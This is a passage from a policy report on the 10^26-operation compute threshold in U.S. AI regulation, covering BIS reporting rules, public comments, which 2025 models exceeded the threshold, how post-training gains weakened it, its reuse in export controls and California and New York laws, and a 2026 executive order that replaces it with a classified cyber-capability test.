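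BIS may have had other reasons, such as wanting to ask biologists different questions. The biological number was the only one of the three that BIS did not carry into its permanent scheme, but BIS did not withdraw or replace it either.

BIS expected the number of companies to grow, but added that future updates to the technical conditions "may limit" the growth, so it already had a higher threshold in mind. For its claim that 10^26 was above virtually all models, BIS cited an April 2024 study by Epoch AI. In that study, Epoch AI calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 that same year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually, and suggested that thresholds for monitoring might have to rise. BIS kept the number anyway, which makes sense if the purpose was to start receiving reports when the next generation of models arrived.

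### What the public comments asked for

BIS invited comments on the quarterly reporting schedule, the storage of sensitive information and the thresholds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for annual reports in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), arguing that BIS had not justified quarterly ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association recommended reports once or twice a year (CCIA, 2024).

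In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute itself. Omaar also wanted BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models so that reporting would not put their developers at a disadvantage.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the reporting requirements in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). It asked Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have answered the doubts about the Defense Production Act and protected the scheme from a new president. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed an additional, voluntary reporting channel for company staff and outsiders in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. This channel could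 have provided information about models below 10^26, which the mandatory reports would have missed.

Comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS is not known to have finalized either this rule or the cloud rule before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It also never issued the replacement conditions that the order had called for, so the three default numbers stayed in effect until the order was revoked.

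### The models that passed 10^26

In October 2023, officials predicted that the next generation of leading models would probably exceed the threshold. The first model known to have done so was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, more than 15 months after Biden signed the order and about a month after Trump revoked it.

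The timing matched the forecast from growth rates published in 2023, which implied a date between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. The order would have applied to Grok-3 before its release, since developers had to report planned and current training, and xAI must have done much of the training while the order was in force.

The table gives estimates for some of the largest models of 2025. All but the Grok 4 figure come from a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025.

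| Model | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Significant uncertainty | 5 times above |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | 4.6 times above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Probably above |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Uncertain |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but still in training | Below |

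Only Grok-3 is clearly above the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was likely, a range from half the threshold to twice it. The estimate for Grok 4 relies largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague", but it would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

GPT-4.5 is the hardest model to place above or below the threshold. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, and in its own checks these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 is too low by a factor of at least 1.6, the model is over the threshold. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. At the usual rate of about 10^18 operations per dollar,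 that would be well above 10^26 operations. Because even specialists can't apply the threshold from outside, it depends on companies reporting honestly.

Grok-3 used about 22 times GPT-4's estimated compute. It would have passed a threshold of 3 × 10^26 as well, but not one of 10^27. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26. Developers have disclosed little about their newest models, and some have probably used more compute than that. Even so, the government would have waited much longer for its first report under a threshold of 10^27, which supports the drafters' choice of 10^26.

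The forecast was less accurate about which models would be covered. Officials had spoken of the next generation of models as a group, and commentators expected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind to reach the threshold first. xAI was neither on that list nor among the seven companies that had made voluntary commitments in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6.3 × 10^25 operations, so the order would not have required reports on them.

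### Why some of the best models stayed below it

OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a change in how companies train models. Until 2024, developers usually used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the later stage that includes fine-tuning.

Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to use post-training to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI's illustration goes like this:

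1. A developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.
2. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training makes the model much more capable.
3. The developer can therefore cut pre-training to about $20 million and still get the original performance.

The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data. If it is approximately right, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2025 could have matched one that would have needed 10^26 under the old method. The threshold would have covered only the model trained with the old method.

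OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more time, and the company was under pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar choice across the industry, where companies put much of their compute into experiments to find the most efficient method before committing to a long, expensive run. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

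BIS's definition of training included fine-tuning, so post-training compute counted. This would have helped a little, but it would not have made up for a tenfold fall in pre-training compute. The definition also would not have covered compute spent on experiments, or on running a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, which Epoch AI mentions as another difficulty in measuring training compute.

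Epoch AI still expected compute to matter. It thought developers would exhaust the easy gains from post-training within about a year and then return to bigger runs, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. The drafters' forecast failed mostly because they assumed that more capable models would be trained with more operations, which was about to stop being true for a while.

In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. These were its central estimates. If investment stalled, the figure for 2030 would be 61, and in a boom it would be 528. All these figures count a model and its fine-tuned versions only once. Epoch AI estimated the size of the largest future training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, and assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as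 they had been in the past. BIS, which thought the threshold would affect at most 15 companies, would have needed to raise it within a few years, as it seems to have expected.

### Export controls and state laws that reused 10^26

Five days before Trump revoked the order, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced chips and models. It required licences to export the weights of certain closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS had used the same threshold for quarterly reporting by email, though Heim and Koessler argue that a heavier duty calls for a higher threshold. Open models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

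California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

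A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter transparency law that kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning towards the compute total, a point BIS had left unclear.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same combined thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. It added a lower cost threshold for models that a developer trains on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

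The California bills almost certainly took the number from Biden's order, because they also use its unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Scott Wiener gave the fullest reason known from any legislator, which was that the 10^26 threshold exempted models already tested and found to lack highly hazardous capabilities. That was a reasonable argument in 2024, but by September 2025 at least one model had passed the threshold, so it no longer separated tested models from untested ones. It was still practical, because companies knew it and could comply with several laws by making one calculation.

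The spread of the 10^26 threshold is poor evidence that the original choice was right. Legislators added conditions about cost and revenue, which suggests they did not trust compute alone to identify the right developers.

### The 2026 order and its classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. Section 3 directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines that level after consulting other officials. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up the process.

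A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence. The government has also acted on capabilities outside this scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

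This approach avoids the main weakness of 10^26 because it can cover a small model that is good at hacking without covering a large one that isn't. But the process is secret, whereas anyone with enough information about a model could work out whether Biden's thresholds covered it. James Sanders, a researcher at CNAS, points out that any threshold either rises over time to capture only the most advanced models or stays fixed and captures a growing share of models. A secret process lets officials choose between the two as they go, but the public has to trust them to choose well. Sanders also notes that the tests cover only cyber risks, so nothing replaces the biological threshold.

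Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify. The order does not provide a way to settle a disagreement over the answer.
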